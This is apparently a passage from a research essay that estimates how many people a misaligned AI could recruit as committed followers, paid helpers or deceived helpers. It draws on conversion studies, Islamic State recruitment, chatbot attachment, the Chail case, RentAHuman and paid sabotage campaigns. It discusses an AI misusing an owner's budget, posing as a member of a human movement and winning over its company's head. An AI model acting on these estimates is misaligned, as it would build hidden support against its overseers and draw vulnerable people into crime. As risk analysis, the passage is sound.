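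Lofland and Stark list seven conditions for conversion. Converts had been under lasting strain, tended to see their problems in religious terms, and were already looking for a new faith. They met the group at a turning point, such as failing at college, and formed a bond with at least one member. They had no close friends or relatives outside the group who were in a position to object. People who met these six conditions became what Lofland and Stark call verbal converts, who sincerely professed the belief but did little about it. To become total converts, who gave the group their wages and all their spare time, they also needed intensive contact with members, daily or even hourly.

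Friendship usually came before belief. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." Personal ties could also draw people away. One newly married student gave up the group for his wife's sake while he still thought its message was probably true.

Verbal converts resemble sympathetic helpers, and total converts resemble committed recruits. The group's missionary verbally converted five people many months before any of them committed fully. They committed fully only after the missionary moved in with some of them and so lived a few dozen yards from the others.

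The Lofland-Stark model of conversion is based on one tiny group, and Lofland never meant it for other movements, according to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, compared it with recruitment to a Buddhist movement in America and found little support for the model as a whole. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, reviewed ten case studies and rejected several of the conditions. The two they singled out as holding up best, the bond with members and intensive contact, are the ones that concern community.

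Stark and William Bainbridge later published results from Mormon missionaries that show how large the difference can be. Missionaries who knocked on strangers' doors converted about one person in 1,000. When people met missionaries in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half converted. Much of this 500-fold gap must come from self-selection, because someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is probably interested already.

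Most people resist recruitment even after intensive contact. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop near London in 1979, when newspapers were accusing the Church of brainwashing. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* that 90 percent of them did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), 4 percent of the guests were full-time members after two years. An American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results.

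Critics of the Church replied that 4 percent is remarkably high for such a large commitment. It is about a thousand times Islamic State's headline rate. But the guests had already met a member, accepted an invitation and given up several days, so they were very different from people who had only seen a message. Because the Church had so few such guests and members kept leaving, it had fewer than 150 members in Britain.

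An AI could provide part of what these groups provided. It could be available at any hour, and many people easily feel close to a chatbot. But it couldn't move into someone's house, and at first it would have no other members to introduce. Its early followers might be lonely people. Stark argues in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* that movements which recruit isolated people grow slowly, because such recruits bring no friends with them. This would slow an AI's growth less than a church's, because the AI could contact each new person itself.

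### The afterlife

A recruiter can promise paradise without having to provide anything, and no one can check whether the promise is kept. To a believer, the promise can make even certain death seem worthwhile. But the economists Laurence Iannaccone and Eli Berman attribute most of the strength of demanding religious groups to the help members give each other while they are alive. These groups require sacrifices, such as giving up ordinary pleasures or studying for years, which drive away people who would take the group's help and give nothing back. Those who stay can rely on each other for money, work and childcare, and Berman argues that this also makes them unusually hard for the police to turn into informers.

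Some evidence suggests that religion has an effect of its own. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 American communes from the nineteenth century and found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, a pattern absent among secular communes. But belief in an afterlife may not be the cause. In 2009, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues analysed surveys of Palestinian Muslims and found that those who attended the mosque often were more likely to support suicide attacks, while those who prayed often were not. People who expect a reward from God presumably pray, so the result suggests that belonging to a congregation matters more than expecting a reward.

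Secular movements have also found people willing to die. Robert Pape counted 315 suicide attacks worldwide between 1980 and 2003. The Tamil Tigers, a secular separatist group in Sri Lanka, carried out 76 of them, more than any other organisation.

An AI could offer a secular equivalent of the afterlife, such as a longer life through new medicine or a privileged place in a future it controlled. Nobody knows how many people would believe such an offer. The Tamil Tigers' record gives little reason to lower the estimate separately for the lack of an afterlife, except perhaps for tasks that would probably kill the helper.

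### What moved Islamic State's audience

Tamar Mitts, Gregoire Phillips and Barbara Walter compared these appeals directly in *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns*. They used machine learning to sort the audio and video that Islamic State released in 2015 and 2016 by theme, and found Twitter accounts that had shared it. For each release, they compared what those accounts' followers wrote the day before and the day after with what similar users who did not follow the accounts wrote. The study covered about 26,000 recruitment messages and more than 200,000 followers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How ISIS Really Recruits its Members*.

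*Essays on Extremist Media Strategies and Radicalization* (Phillips, 2022) includes a longer version of the study that gives the size of the effects. Overall, propaganda raised the amount of pro-Islamic State writing by about 2.5 percent over its earlier level. Material about comradeship among the fighters raised it by more than 13 percent, material about the mistreatment of Muslims by about 11 percent, and material about public services, marriage and family life by about 9 percent. Religious teaching and calls to jihad also raised it. Scenes of brutal violence lowered it among everyone except the group's most extreme supporters.

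Comradeship therefore did at least as well as any other appeal, which fits the research on conversion. But all the effects are modest. Columbia Magazine writes that the internet "lit up" with people declaring they would join, which overstates a 13 percent rise. The people in the study already followed accounts that spread the propaganda, and the researchers measured what they tweeted, not whether they joined.

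The headline rate of 39 per million counts people as exposed if they saw part of a beheading video. According to these findings, brutal violence was the least persuasive material Islamic State published. Other things being equal, a recruiter with friendlier material might win over somewhat more than 39 per million viewers.

American University's *How ISIS Propaganda Influences Public Sympathy* describes an analysis of about 1,600 interviews held in Turkey in 2016. People who had come across Islamic State's message through someone they knew were more likely to sympathise with the group than people who had seen it on television or social media. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because sympathisers may choose friends who agree with them. It also rests on fewer than 130 sympathisers, since 92 percent of those interviewed had no sympathy for the group.

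Hamid and Ariza, in *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, examined 439 people who carried out or planned jihadist attacks in eight Western countries between 2014 and 2021. They judged that 54 percent had radicalised mostly offline and 18 percent mostly online, in contact with recruiters or like-minded people. Only 2 percent, or eight people, had radicalised through propaganda with no known social contact. The true share may be higher, since Hamid and Ariza put people in this group only if the authorities had publicly described them that way. About a quarter had radicalised both online and offline, or in ways the researchers could not establish.

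The 2 percent figure suits an AI that only publishes propaganda. An AI that can hold a conversation is more like the online recruiters and friends who influenced the 18 percent, so the better figure for it is both groups combined, or 20 percent of the total.

Interviews with Islamic State members give a similar share. Anne Speckhard of the International Center for the Study of Violent Extremism (ICSVE) interviewed 236 defectors, returnees and prisoners. Speckhard and Ellenberg's *Is Internet Recruitment Enough to Seduce a Vulnerable Individual Into Terrorism?* reports that 35 of the men (17.7 percent) and 8 of the women (21.1 percent) had travelled to Syria or Iraq because of internet recruitment alone. Many of the others already lived there, and the article's percentages imply that at least 28 percent of the foreigners had come without any face-to-face recruitment. Some of the prisoners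 may have blamed a stranger online to protect a friend, which would make the share too high.

"Internet recruitment" in these interviews includes messages from recruiters, friends and relatives. Kimberly Pullman, a Canadian who married an Islamic State member online, said that many of the women had never seen the videos and were drawn in by intimacy with a particular person.

Removing face-to-face contact therefore seems to leave 20 to 30 percent of committed recruits, a three- to fivefold reduction. This replaces the rougher adjustment from 39 to 13 per million, which counted anyone with links to jihadist circles online. But even these recruits were talking to human beings who were inviting them to a real place, something an AI might not be able to offer.

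### Attachment to AI systems

An AI can already offer people some sense of community or identity. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model known for its warmth, with GPT-5. Users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. When the company withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, around 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it.

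The petition drew about 25 signatures for every million of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, or perhaps 800,000 people. Among them, the rate was about 25,000 signatures per million. Signing a petition takes a minute, and some people signed because the model suited their work. But these users organised on behalf of an AI, and succeeded once, without any sign that the AI had planned the campaign.

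Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes how, in the spring of 2025, some users' chatbots, mostly running GPT-4o, took on mystical personas that claimed to be conscious. The users built websites and forums for these personas, campaigned for AI rights, and posted text meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. They were effectively sympathetic helpers, doing unpaid work for an AI character. Lopez found that many of them had used psychedelic drugs, had a history of mental illness or were interested in mysticism.

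Lopez worked from public posts, so it is hard to tell how common this was. If 10,000 people did it (an invented figure), that would be about 13 per million weekly ChatGPT users. It is also unclear whether the user or the chatbot was leading. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user will develop a mystical persona if the user wants one, and from the outside this would look much the same as a persona recruiting a follower.

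The companies' own figures cover far more people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the share of weekly users whose messages showed possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the share whose messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, used an AI system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. They looked for strong attachment and for conversations that could seriously distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.

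| Sign | What the company counted | Share | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Users active in a week | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Possible psychosis or mania, ChatGPT | Users active in a week | 0.07% | 700 |
| Severe attachment to Claude | Conversations | 1 in 1,200 | 830 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, Claude | Conversations | 1 in 1,300 | 770 |

The rows for Claude count conversations, and one person may have hundreds of them. The share of people affected over a year could therefore be higher than the rate in the table, or lower if a few heavy users account for most of the cases. All four figures depend on automated classifiers, which make many mistakes when detecting something this rare. We also can't infer from possible psychosis whether a person would do what a chatbot asked.

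Even so, 0.15 percent of 800 million is 1.2 million people a week, far more than any extremist movement's online following. This group formed around a product that wasn't trying to recruit anyone. A misaligned AI might start with a population that already liked it, although those people would not share its identity.

### The Chail case

Only one well-documented case connects this kind of attachment to a serious political crime. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. Three weeks earlier, he had created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

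The sentencing remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard (2023), in *R v Chail*, show that the chatbot didn't recruit Chail. He had formed the plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. His story fits significance quest theory quite well. He was lonely, had failed to get into the Ministry of Defence Police, and told a psychiatrist that the plan was meant to give his life a purpose. By December he was also psychotic.

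The chatbot, Sarai, may have strengthened Chail's resolve. Two of the psychiatrists who gave evidence thought so, although they disagreed about much else. Chail expected to die and believed that he and Sarai would then be together. When he told the chatbot this, it agreed. He later called this "quite a big motivating factor". A commercial app had, in effect, offered him companionship and an afterlife, though nobody intended it to.

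But Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted Chail's account that he remembered those words while hiding in the castle grounds and that they made him give himself up. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares the chatbot to a human accomplice and says the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Hilliard's sentencing remarks are more cautious. He treated Chail's belief that he could reach Sarai through the app as one of several delusions, and said that Chail's idea of killing the Queen came before his illness.

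The case shows that a chatbot can do a lot to encourage or discourage violence by a very ill person who is attached to it. An AI with a consistent aim would presumably not have given Chail a reason to stop. But he was already committed to a violent plan, so the case is no reason to raise the estimated rate at which an AI could turn ordinary users into committed recruits.

### Borrowing a human cause

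An AI could support an existing movement, or pose as one of its human members, instead of asking people to join the AI's own side. It could then appeal to the identity, community and perhaps afterlife that the movement already offers. If it recruited for a group like Islamic State and was as effective as the group's own online recruiters, the only reduction would be the one for face-to-face contact. The rate would then be 20 to 30 percent of 39 per million, or about 8 to 12 per million.

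The drawback is that the recruits would be committed to the movement, so the AI could use them only for tasks that made sense as part of that cause. They might travel or fight for it, but they would want to know why it needed them to guard a data centre. Some would have joined anyway, so they would not add to the number of people willing to act.

Violent movements also attract a lot of police attention. In Hamid and Ariza's data, 12 percent of people radicalised mostly online completed their attacks, compared with 29 percent of those radicalised mostly offline. Several of the online group were caught because the person they had asked for help online was an informer or an undercover officer. A recruiter who worked only online would probably lose a large share of recruits for the same reason.

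A legal cause would be safer and have many more supporters, though most would offer only small favours. Campaigning for AI rights is an obvious candidate, because an AI could ask for help openly and the request would make sense. The correction for deception covers whether people would keep helping after they discovered a false identity.

### Whether slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough

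Some people think that recruitment rates hardly matter, because an AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could gain power through a few well-placed people. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each won control of a country largely by getting others to follow them. An AI could support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It might also win over the head of the company that built it, who would already be inclined to believe it was benevolent. Ordinary followers should also be easier to recruit to a god that answers prayers than to one that stays silent, and some chatbot users have already wrecked their lives over a persona.

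Sceptics argue that AI may take longer to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics, because evolution has been shaping people to persuade each other, and to resist persuasion, for far longer than anyone has done mathematics. They add that persuasion depends on more than words. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and games of dominance, and the musician Daryl Davis got men to leave the Ku Klux Klan by befriending them. People also grow wary of a new kind of manipulation once they have seen it work. Finally, the people who fall for chatbots may not have the skills an AI would need. One sceptic has the impression that most people who say they love an AI are older women, while the engineers and security experts it would need tend to be young men who find its manner grating.

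The last objection rests on one person's familiarity with online forums, and attachment could spread as the systems improve. The appeal to history has a more serious flaw, because it counts the successes and leaves out the failures. For each Lenin there were thousands of revolutionaries who ended up in prison or in obscurity. The low success rate doesn't defeat the argument, since an AI that supported thousands of candidates would need only one to succeed. But every failure would give someone a chance to notice what the AI was doing, and a dictator who owed everything to an AI might still turn on it.

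The argument is most convincing about the head of a company, who may talk to the AI every day and can give it things that no crowd of volunteers could. A recruitment rate predicts how many people out of a million will join, so it is almost no help in predicting whether one particular person will.

### The size of the correction

The rate should clearly be lower for committed recruits to an AI's own cause. Starting without a shared identity lowers it by a factor of 4 to 16, and doing without face-to-face contact by a factor of 3 to 5. Together, these reductions lower the estimate from 39 per million to between about 0.5 and 3 per million. The two reductions may overlap, because converts may have relied on the internet more than other recruits did, and in that case the true rate is nearer the top of this range.

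Attached users could add a little to the estimate. Suppose that the 1,500 per million who show strong attachment to ChatGPT correspond to people with radical opinions. Among American Muslims who told pollsters that jihad was a personal duty, at most about one in 650 acted on it. The same proportion of attached users would give 2.3 committed recruits per million. This analogy is very loose, since being fond of a chatbot is nothing like believing in a duty to fight, but it suggests that attachment wouldn't change the estimate greatly. Including attached users gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 5 per million, which is 8 to 80 times lower than the headline rate. An AI that reached ten million people would then get between 5 and 50 committed recruits, compared with 390 at the uncorrected rate.

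The correction for sympathetic helpers is much smaller and could raise or lower the estimate. They don't need to share an identity with the recruiter or live among believers, and Lofland and Stark's verbal converts needed little more than a friend in the group and a message they were ready to hear. Islamic State had about two supportive Twitter accounts for each foreigner who joined it, which would suggest around 80 sympathisers per million people exposed. The petition for GPT-4o attracted 25 signers per million ChatGPT users without any request from the model. If one in ten of the strongly attached users would do a small favour when asked (an invented share), that would be 150 per million. Compared with the 80, these two figures imply a correction factor between about a third and two. The real uncertainty is wider, because the ratio of sympathisers to recruits varies so much between movements.

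| Kind of helper | Extremist starting rate, per million | Correction | Corrected rate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed recruit to the AI's own cause | 39 | Divide by 8 to 80 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Committed recruit to a borrowed cause | 39 | Divide by 3 to 5 | 8 to 12 |
| Sympathetic helper | About 80 | Multiply by 0.3 to 2 | 25 to 150 |

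## Correcting for payment

People are less likely to join an AI's cause because it offers no shared identity, community or afterlife, but a paid courier can deliver a parcel for $25 without believing in the cause. The people predisposed to say yes are those who need $25, and they are far more common than people predisposed to join a group like Islamic State.

This means there is no extremist recruitment rate to correct for paid help. The relevant rates come from labour markets when the job is legal, and from hired crime when it is not. Recent evidence on legal jobs comes from a website where AI agents hire people, and evidence on illegal ones comes from campaigns in which Russia and Iran have paid strangers online for sabotage and spying. The results for legal and illegal jobs are very different.

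### A market where AI agents hire people

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public job listings on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the site opened. The listings offered 12,049 places, because one listing can hire many people. The figure of more than 11,000 job ads in news reports, such as Semafor's, probably referred to places. Two listings offered about a million dollars as a joke. The others paid between $1 and $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25, and more than a third of all listings paid less than $10.

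About a third of the listings (99) came through channels built for software. People can use these channels too, but one account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them, which suggests automation. The share of listings posted by software could be higher than a third, because software can also post through the ordinary website.

Workers could not tell whether an AI was hiring them. The site labels each client, and 300 of the 303 listings carried the label "human", including all 99 that came through the software channels. The labels were only slightly more informative by 31 May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found an agent or bot label on 72 of 779 job listings, but those 72 came from just 20 client names, and nobody had verified the labels. Built In also reports that human founders were steering some of the supposed bots. RentAHuman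 therefore shows what people will do for a client who may or may not be an AI. Still, the site advertises AI employers on its front page, so the people who signed up presumably didn't mind the idea of working for one.

According to the text of Mehta and Deshkumar's paper, the listings had received 50,953 applications and 568,948 views:

50,953 ÷ 568,948 ≈ 9.0 applications per 100 views

A table in the same paper lists 29,953 applications, or 5.3 per 100 views. The two totals differ by exactly 21,000, so one is probably a mistake, but it isn't clear which. A range of 5 to 9 applications per 100 views is safest.

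Neither figure is the rate at which people in general would accept a job. Views overcount people, because someone who opens twenty listings and applies for one adds twenty views and one application. Most visitors presumably came to look for work, or out of curiosity about a site in the news, so they were as self-selected as the viewers of Islamic State's videos. Applying also takes much less effort than doing the job.

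The February figures may also reflect the excitement of the launch. The median listing had 29 applications in February, but nearly half of the job listings in YeckehZaare's May sample had none. Clients had cancelled over half of the listings in that sample, which may explain part of the difference. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, recommends repeating Mehta and Deshkumar's study on other platforms and at other times before generalising from it.

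Their paper also seems to misstate how many jobs found workers. It gives 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4 percent, as filled or partly filled. That can't be right, because the paper also counts 168 listings as still open and 50 as cancelled. The 295 must be the number of filled places:

295 ÷ 12,049 ≈ 2.4 percent

(The paper's table has 0.8 percent, which is the result if one leaves out nine partly filled listings that account for 194 of the 295.) The fill rate was low because clients hired very few of the people who applied, not because people were unwilling to work. There were at least two applications for every place.

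RentAHuman grew very quickly and then almost stopped growing. It had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and 776,000 by July, according to JURIST. In early December 2026 its website listed just over 787,000 profiles. The site doesn't publish a count of completed jobs, but in March one of its founders put the number at about 5,500, fewer than one for every hundred people registered at the time. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

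Estimates of risk depend heavily on whether people avoid jobs that look dishonest, and many on RentAHuman did not. A listing that paid $15 to create new e-mail accounts for the client drew 87 applications from 841 views, or about 10 per 100, slightly above the average. Another, which offered $60 for help getting past a login check, drew 79 applications. These are only two listings, and some applicants may have been scammers themselves, but neither listing gives any sign that an obviously suspicious task drives most applicants away.

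### Sabotage for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled around half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Russia then wanted things done in places where it had few people of its own, which is much like the problem an AI would have, so it hired local people and criminals. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites an estimate by the risk firm Dragonfly that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of incidents in Europe before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024.

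ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the people Russia hired. It covers 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 perpetrators. About 95 percent had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and nearly all acted at least partly for money. The true numbers are probably higher, since German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone but rarely identify the people responsible.

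The campaign has continued since then. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that arson attacks doubled from 7 to 14 in the year to September 2026, according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The institute describes the largest group of perpetrators as unskilled people, often criminals or vulnerable individuals, whom recruiters find online.

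Eleven of ICCT's 172 perpetrators were under 18 and another 14 were between 18 and 21, although news stories sometimes suggest that they are all teenagers. The largest group was immigrants and refugees from former Soviet states, most of whom were in their thirties to fifties and short of money. Forty-four of the 172 had a criminal record.

At least 25 of the 172, or 15 percent, knew that they were working for Russian intelligence. They were almost all of the 26 people whom ICCT classes as believers because they clearly supported the Kremlin. ICCT doesn't say how many of the others knew, but many of the youngest did not know who the client was. Court cases are imperfect evidence of who knew, because defendants have good reason to deny it.

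Pay depends on the job. Recruits earn a few dollars for graffiti and up to $10,000 for more serious crimes, according to Charter 97 (2026). About half of the perpetrators in ICCT's data travelled from another country for the job, and most of them received only a few hundred euros. Russian-backed Telegram channels offered people in Britain £100 for a video of a mosque being vandalised and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle.

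Most of the known plots went ahead. An earlier version of the dataset had 110 incidents, of which the perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, DW reported, although intelligence services don't announce every plot they stop. The authorities caught many perpetrators afterwards. Prosecutors in Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people over a single plot to send incendiary devices by parcel, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

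These counts can't be turned into a recruitment rate. Nobody knows how many people saw the offers, and the number hired depends both on how many saboteurs Russia wanted and on how many people were willing. Many recruits also came through personal contacts. Friends brought in friends, handlers recruited in prisons, and some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war. About 90 percent of the perpetrators worked with at least one other person. An AI without personal contacts would probably do worse for the same money.

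Criminal gangs hire people in a similar way. In April 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, set up a taskforce against what it calls violence-as-a-service, in which gangs pay outsiders, many of them teenagers they find online, to carry out attacks and killings. In its first six months the taskforce reported 193 arrests, including 63 people who had carried out or planned violence and 84 who had recruited others. People will therefore commit very serious crimes for money, but those who recruit them also run a large risk of arrest. Police can't arrest an AI, so they would have to investigate through its helpers and the money.

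### Spying for Iran

Iran's campaign in Israel is more useful for estimating a rate, because its recruiters contact people in bulk. The reporter Gilad Cohen describes this approach in Ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash*. The Times of Israel's *Ashkelon man indicted for allegedly spying for Iran* reports that even the mayor of Bat Yam, a city near Tel Aviv, received recruitment messages.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel's security agency, the Shin Bet, reported that 25 Israelis and foreign residents faced charges of spying for Iran in 2025 and that it had thwarted 120 separate incidents that year. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* gives the total since October 2023. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz that counted at least 70 arrests. Most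 of those arrested were young, typically between 18 and 27, and nearly all were poor or socially marginal. None had access to classified information or seemed to have an ideological motive.

The payments varied enormously. A network of seven people reportedly received about $300,000, and an army reservist got $1,000, according to Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran*. A soldier who received $21 has spent a year and a half in prison. A 14-year-old boy earned about $1,170.

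No one has published the share of these recruits who knew they were working for Iran, and those who didn't know may often not have asked. The Jerusalem Post reported that some recruits began with what looked like routine paid jobs online and, according to the charges, stayed in contact as the warning signs mounted. DW reported that in an earlier case, some of the women an Iranian operative had befriended on Facebook suspected who he was and took the money anyway.

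Israel has roughly 7 million adults, so the 60 people charged give a minimum rate:

60 ÷ 7 million ≈ 9 per million adults

This rate is very close to the 8 per million Western adults who joined Islamic State, although it covers about half as many years. The rate among people who received an offer must be higher, but we don't know how many did. If one adult in five received one, the same share assumed to have seen the beheading videos, the rate would be 43 per million. If the police have also caught only one recruit in five (an invented figure), it would be about 210 per million.

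This is much lower than the figures from RentAHuman would suggest. Most of the tasks were small, such as photographing a street, and Iran's recruiters had plenty of money. But Israelis who suspected that Iran was behind the tasks knew they would be helping an enemy in wartime and could go to prison for years. An anonymous client with no known enemies might recruit more people for the same tasks. However, the 60 include people who at first thought the work was legal, so the rate for people who knew from the start is lower.

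### Whether money attracts less committed people

The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that a movement's resources affect who joins it. Rebel leaders can't see how committed a volunteer is. A leader without money can only make promises about what will happen after victory, and few people will endure years of hardship for those unless they believe in the cause. A leader with diamonds, drugs or a foreign sponsor can pay immediately, which attracts people who mainly want the money, and they come to outnumber the believers.

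Weinstein based the argument on rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. Uganda's National Resistance Army had little money and was fairly disciplined. Renamo in Mozambique had support from Rhodesia and then South Africa, and it treated civilians brutally.

The Russian and Iranian cases mostly fit the argument. Both countries offered money, and most of their recruits wanted it. Euractiv's commentary *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about Europe. Commitment also seems to have affected what kind of work people would do. In ICCT's data, the believers were willing to carry out more sophisticated attacks, and some had approached Russian intelligence themselves.

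But the believers were also paid more than the others, often several thousand euros. By Weinstein's argument, believers should need less money, and for the same job they probably do. ICCT attributes their higher pay to harder jobs. We can't separate the effect of belief from that of job difficulty, because hardly any unbelievers did the same work for a known sum. The data do show that offering money doesn't keep believers away.

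The evidence on motives is also weaker than it looks. People on trial for sabotage or spying may claim they did it for the money in the hope of a lighter sentence, so the share of believers could be higher than 15 percent. The data also cover only people who were caught or identified. They leave out those who took an advance and disappeared, who would be the best test of whether paid recruits are less reliable.

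Colombia's FARC guerrillas are a well-known problem for Weinstein's argument. They earned a lot from the cocaine trade but paid their fighters no wages and kept strict discipline. The political scientist Francisco Gutiérrez Sanín has used this to argue against greed as an explanation for such groups. The FARC case suggests that a rich recruiter can still attract committed people if it spends the money on something other than pay.

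Weinstein was also writing about armies, whose members have to live and fight together for years. Low commitment is much less of a problem when the job takes an afternoon. The disposable agents in Europe carried out most of the known plots, even though few of them cared much about Russia. But the campaign has not achieved its main aim. The International Institute for Strategic Studies finds that it has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine.

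### What limits paid recruitment

An AI would need its own money or access to someone else's. JURIST notes that an AI agent has no legal identity, and that RentAHuman settles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which require an account in the name of a person or company. Built In also lists cryptocurrency, which needs no bank, as a payment method on the site, but only 13 of the 303 listings in February set their price in it. In practice, the money usually belongs to whoever connected the agent to the site. People already give agents budgets, and Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* mentions an experiment with a laundromat that an AI manages. An AI acting against its owner's wishes would have to misuse such a budget, or earn or steal the money.

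An AI might not need much money to pay recruits. At the median price on RentAHuman, 2,000 errands would cost $50,000. The same sum would pay for only five crimes at $10,000 each, the highest figure reported for Russia's recruits.

Prices should rise with risk, because people want compensation for the chance of going to prison. Prices in Europe do rise with the seriousness of the crime. But the soldier who went to prison over $21 can't have judged the risk correctly, and many of the other sums are tiny compared with what the recruits stood to lose. Current prices may therefore be low because recruits don't expect to be caught. If more arrests make the news, an AI might have to pay considerably more, or fewer people might accept.

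Fraud makes the number of applicants a poor guide to the number of willing people, partly because one person can apply from several accounts. The Markup (2026), a news organisation, reports that it took a job ad off the large job sites within a day because so many candidates were probably fake. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in false accounts on platforms that pay people to help train AI.

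Clients try to protect themselves by asking for proof. Nearly a third of the job listings in YeckehZaare's sample asked workers to prove their identity. After YeckehZaare adjusted for how long each listing had been online, listings with heavier demands for proof did not have fewer applications per place, so asking for proof may not put many people off. But it does make workers more likely to ask what the job is for.

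Some clients also cheat by taking work without paying for it. One of the two researchers behind the February study applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and was never accepted or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places, and Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many of these clients got work for free. If so, some workers will stop applying, which would lower the acceptance rate for everyone who hires through the site.

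Some people refuse at any price, and offering money can make people less willing. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site nearby. About 51 percent said yes, but only 25 percent did when the researchers added yearly compensation. The researchers then raised the offer for everyone who had refused it, and only one person changed their mind. The residents had seen accepting the site as a civic duty, and payment made it look like taking a bribe.

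That result probably doesn't apply to ordinary errands, which people expect to be paid for. It's more relevant to insiders, such as engineers with access to a server room. If they see letting an AI in as a betrayal, a larger offer may only make them report it sooner.

### How much to adjust for payment

To get a rate for legal errands, the figure of 5 to 9 applications per 100 views has to be adjusted for the fact that RentAHuman's visitors wanted work. A survey by the Pew Research Center in 2021 found that 9 percent of American adults had earned money through an online gig platform in the previous year. Suppose that these people would respond to an offer at the same rate as RentAHuman's visitors and that nobody else would respond at all. One offer to each of a million adults would then produce:

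0.09 × 0.053 × 1,000,000 ≈ 4,800 acceptances, up to 0.09 × 0.09 × 1,000,000 ≈ 8,100

If half of the applicants are fake or never do the job (an invented share), the lower figure falls to 2,400. These numbers are biased upward because gig workers who aren't looking for a job at that moment would be less interested than the site's visitors, and downward because some people outside the 9 percent would accept if asked directly. A range of 2,400 to 8,100 per million is reasonable for a single offer of a legal job at a normal price, and it is 60 to 200 times the headline rate for Islamic State.

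For work that people can see is criminal, the Israeli figures are a better starting point. They suggest 9 to 210 per million, or from a quarter of the headline rate to about five times that rate. This range is for a hated client and mostly minor tasks, so it could be too high or too low for an AI.

| Kind of helper | Rate per million | Compared with 39 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Paid helper, legal errand | 2,400 to 8,100 for each offer | 60 to 200 times as high |
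| Paid helper, visibly criminal task | 9 to 210 over about two and a half years | A quarter to five times as high |
| Committed recruit to the AI's own cause | 0.5 to 5, unchanged by payment | 8 to 80 times lower |

An AI with an audience of ten million could expect 24,000 to 81,000 people to accept a legal errand and 90 to 2,100 to accept a visibly criminal task.

Payment does not justify raising the rate for committed recruits. Islamic State paid its fighters a monthly wage and often gave them housing, so the figure of 39 per million already includes the effect of some payment. An AI could offer more, but Weinstein's argument implies that higher pay would mostly attract people who want the money. They would count as paid helpers and would have little reason to stay loyal once the police offered them a deal.

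Money might still partly replace loyalty. Organised crime groups have long supported the families of members who go to prison, which gives those members a reason to keep quiet. An AI with a steady income could do the same for a helper whose name is on a lease. This would reduce the AI's need for committed recruits but wouldn't increase their number. It would work only while the payments continued and the helper trusted that they would continue.

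## Correcting for deception

An AI that offers money might get 2,400 to 8,100 people per million to accept a legal errand, but only 9 to 210 per million to accept a task they can see is criminal. These rates depend on how the task looks to the person who gets the offer, so an AI that could make a criminal task look like a legal errand could recruit at the higher rate.

Extremist recruitment figures are almost no help in judging how often deception would work. Islamic State misled its recruits about life in Syria, but they knew which group they were joining and that it was at war. The 39 per million leaves out anyone who helped without knowing it. Better evidence comes from fraud, criminal cases, and the few occasions when AI systems have lied to people.

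### Three kinds of lie

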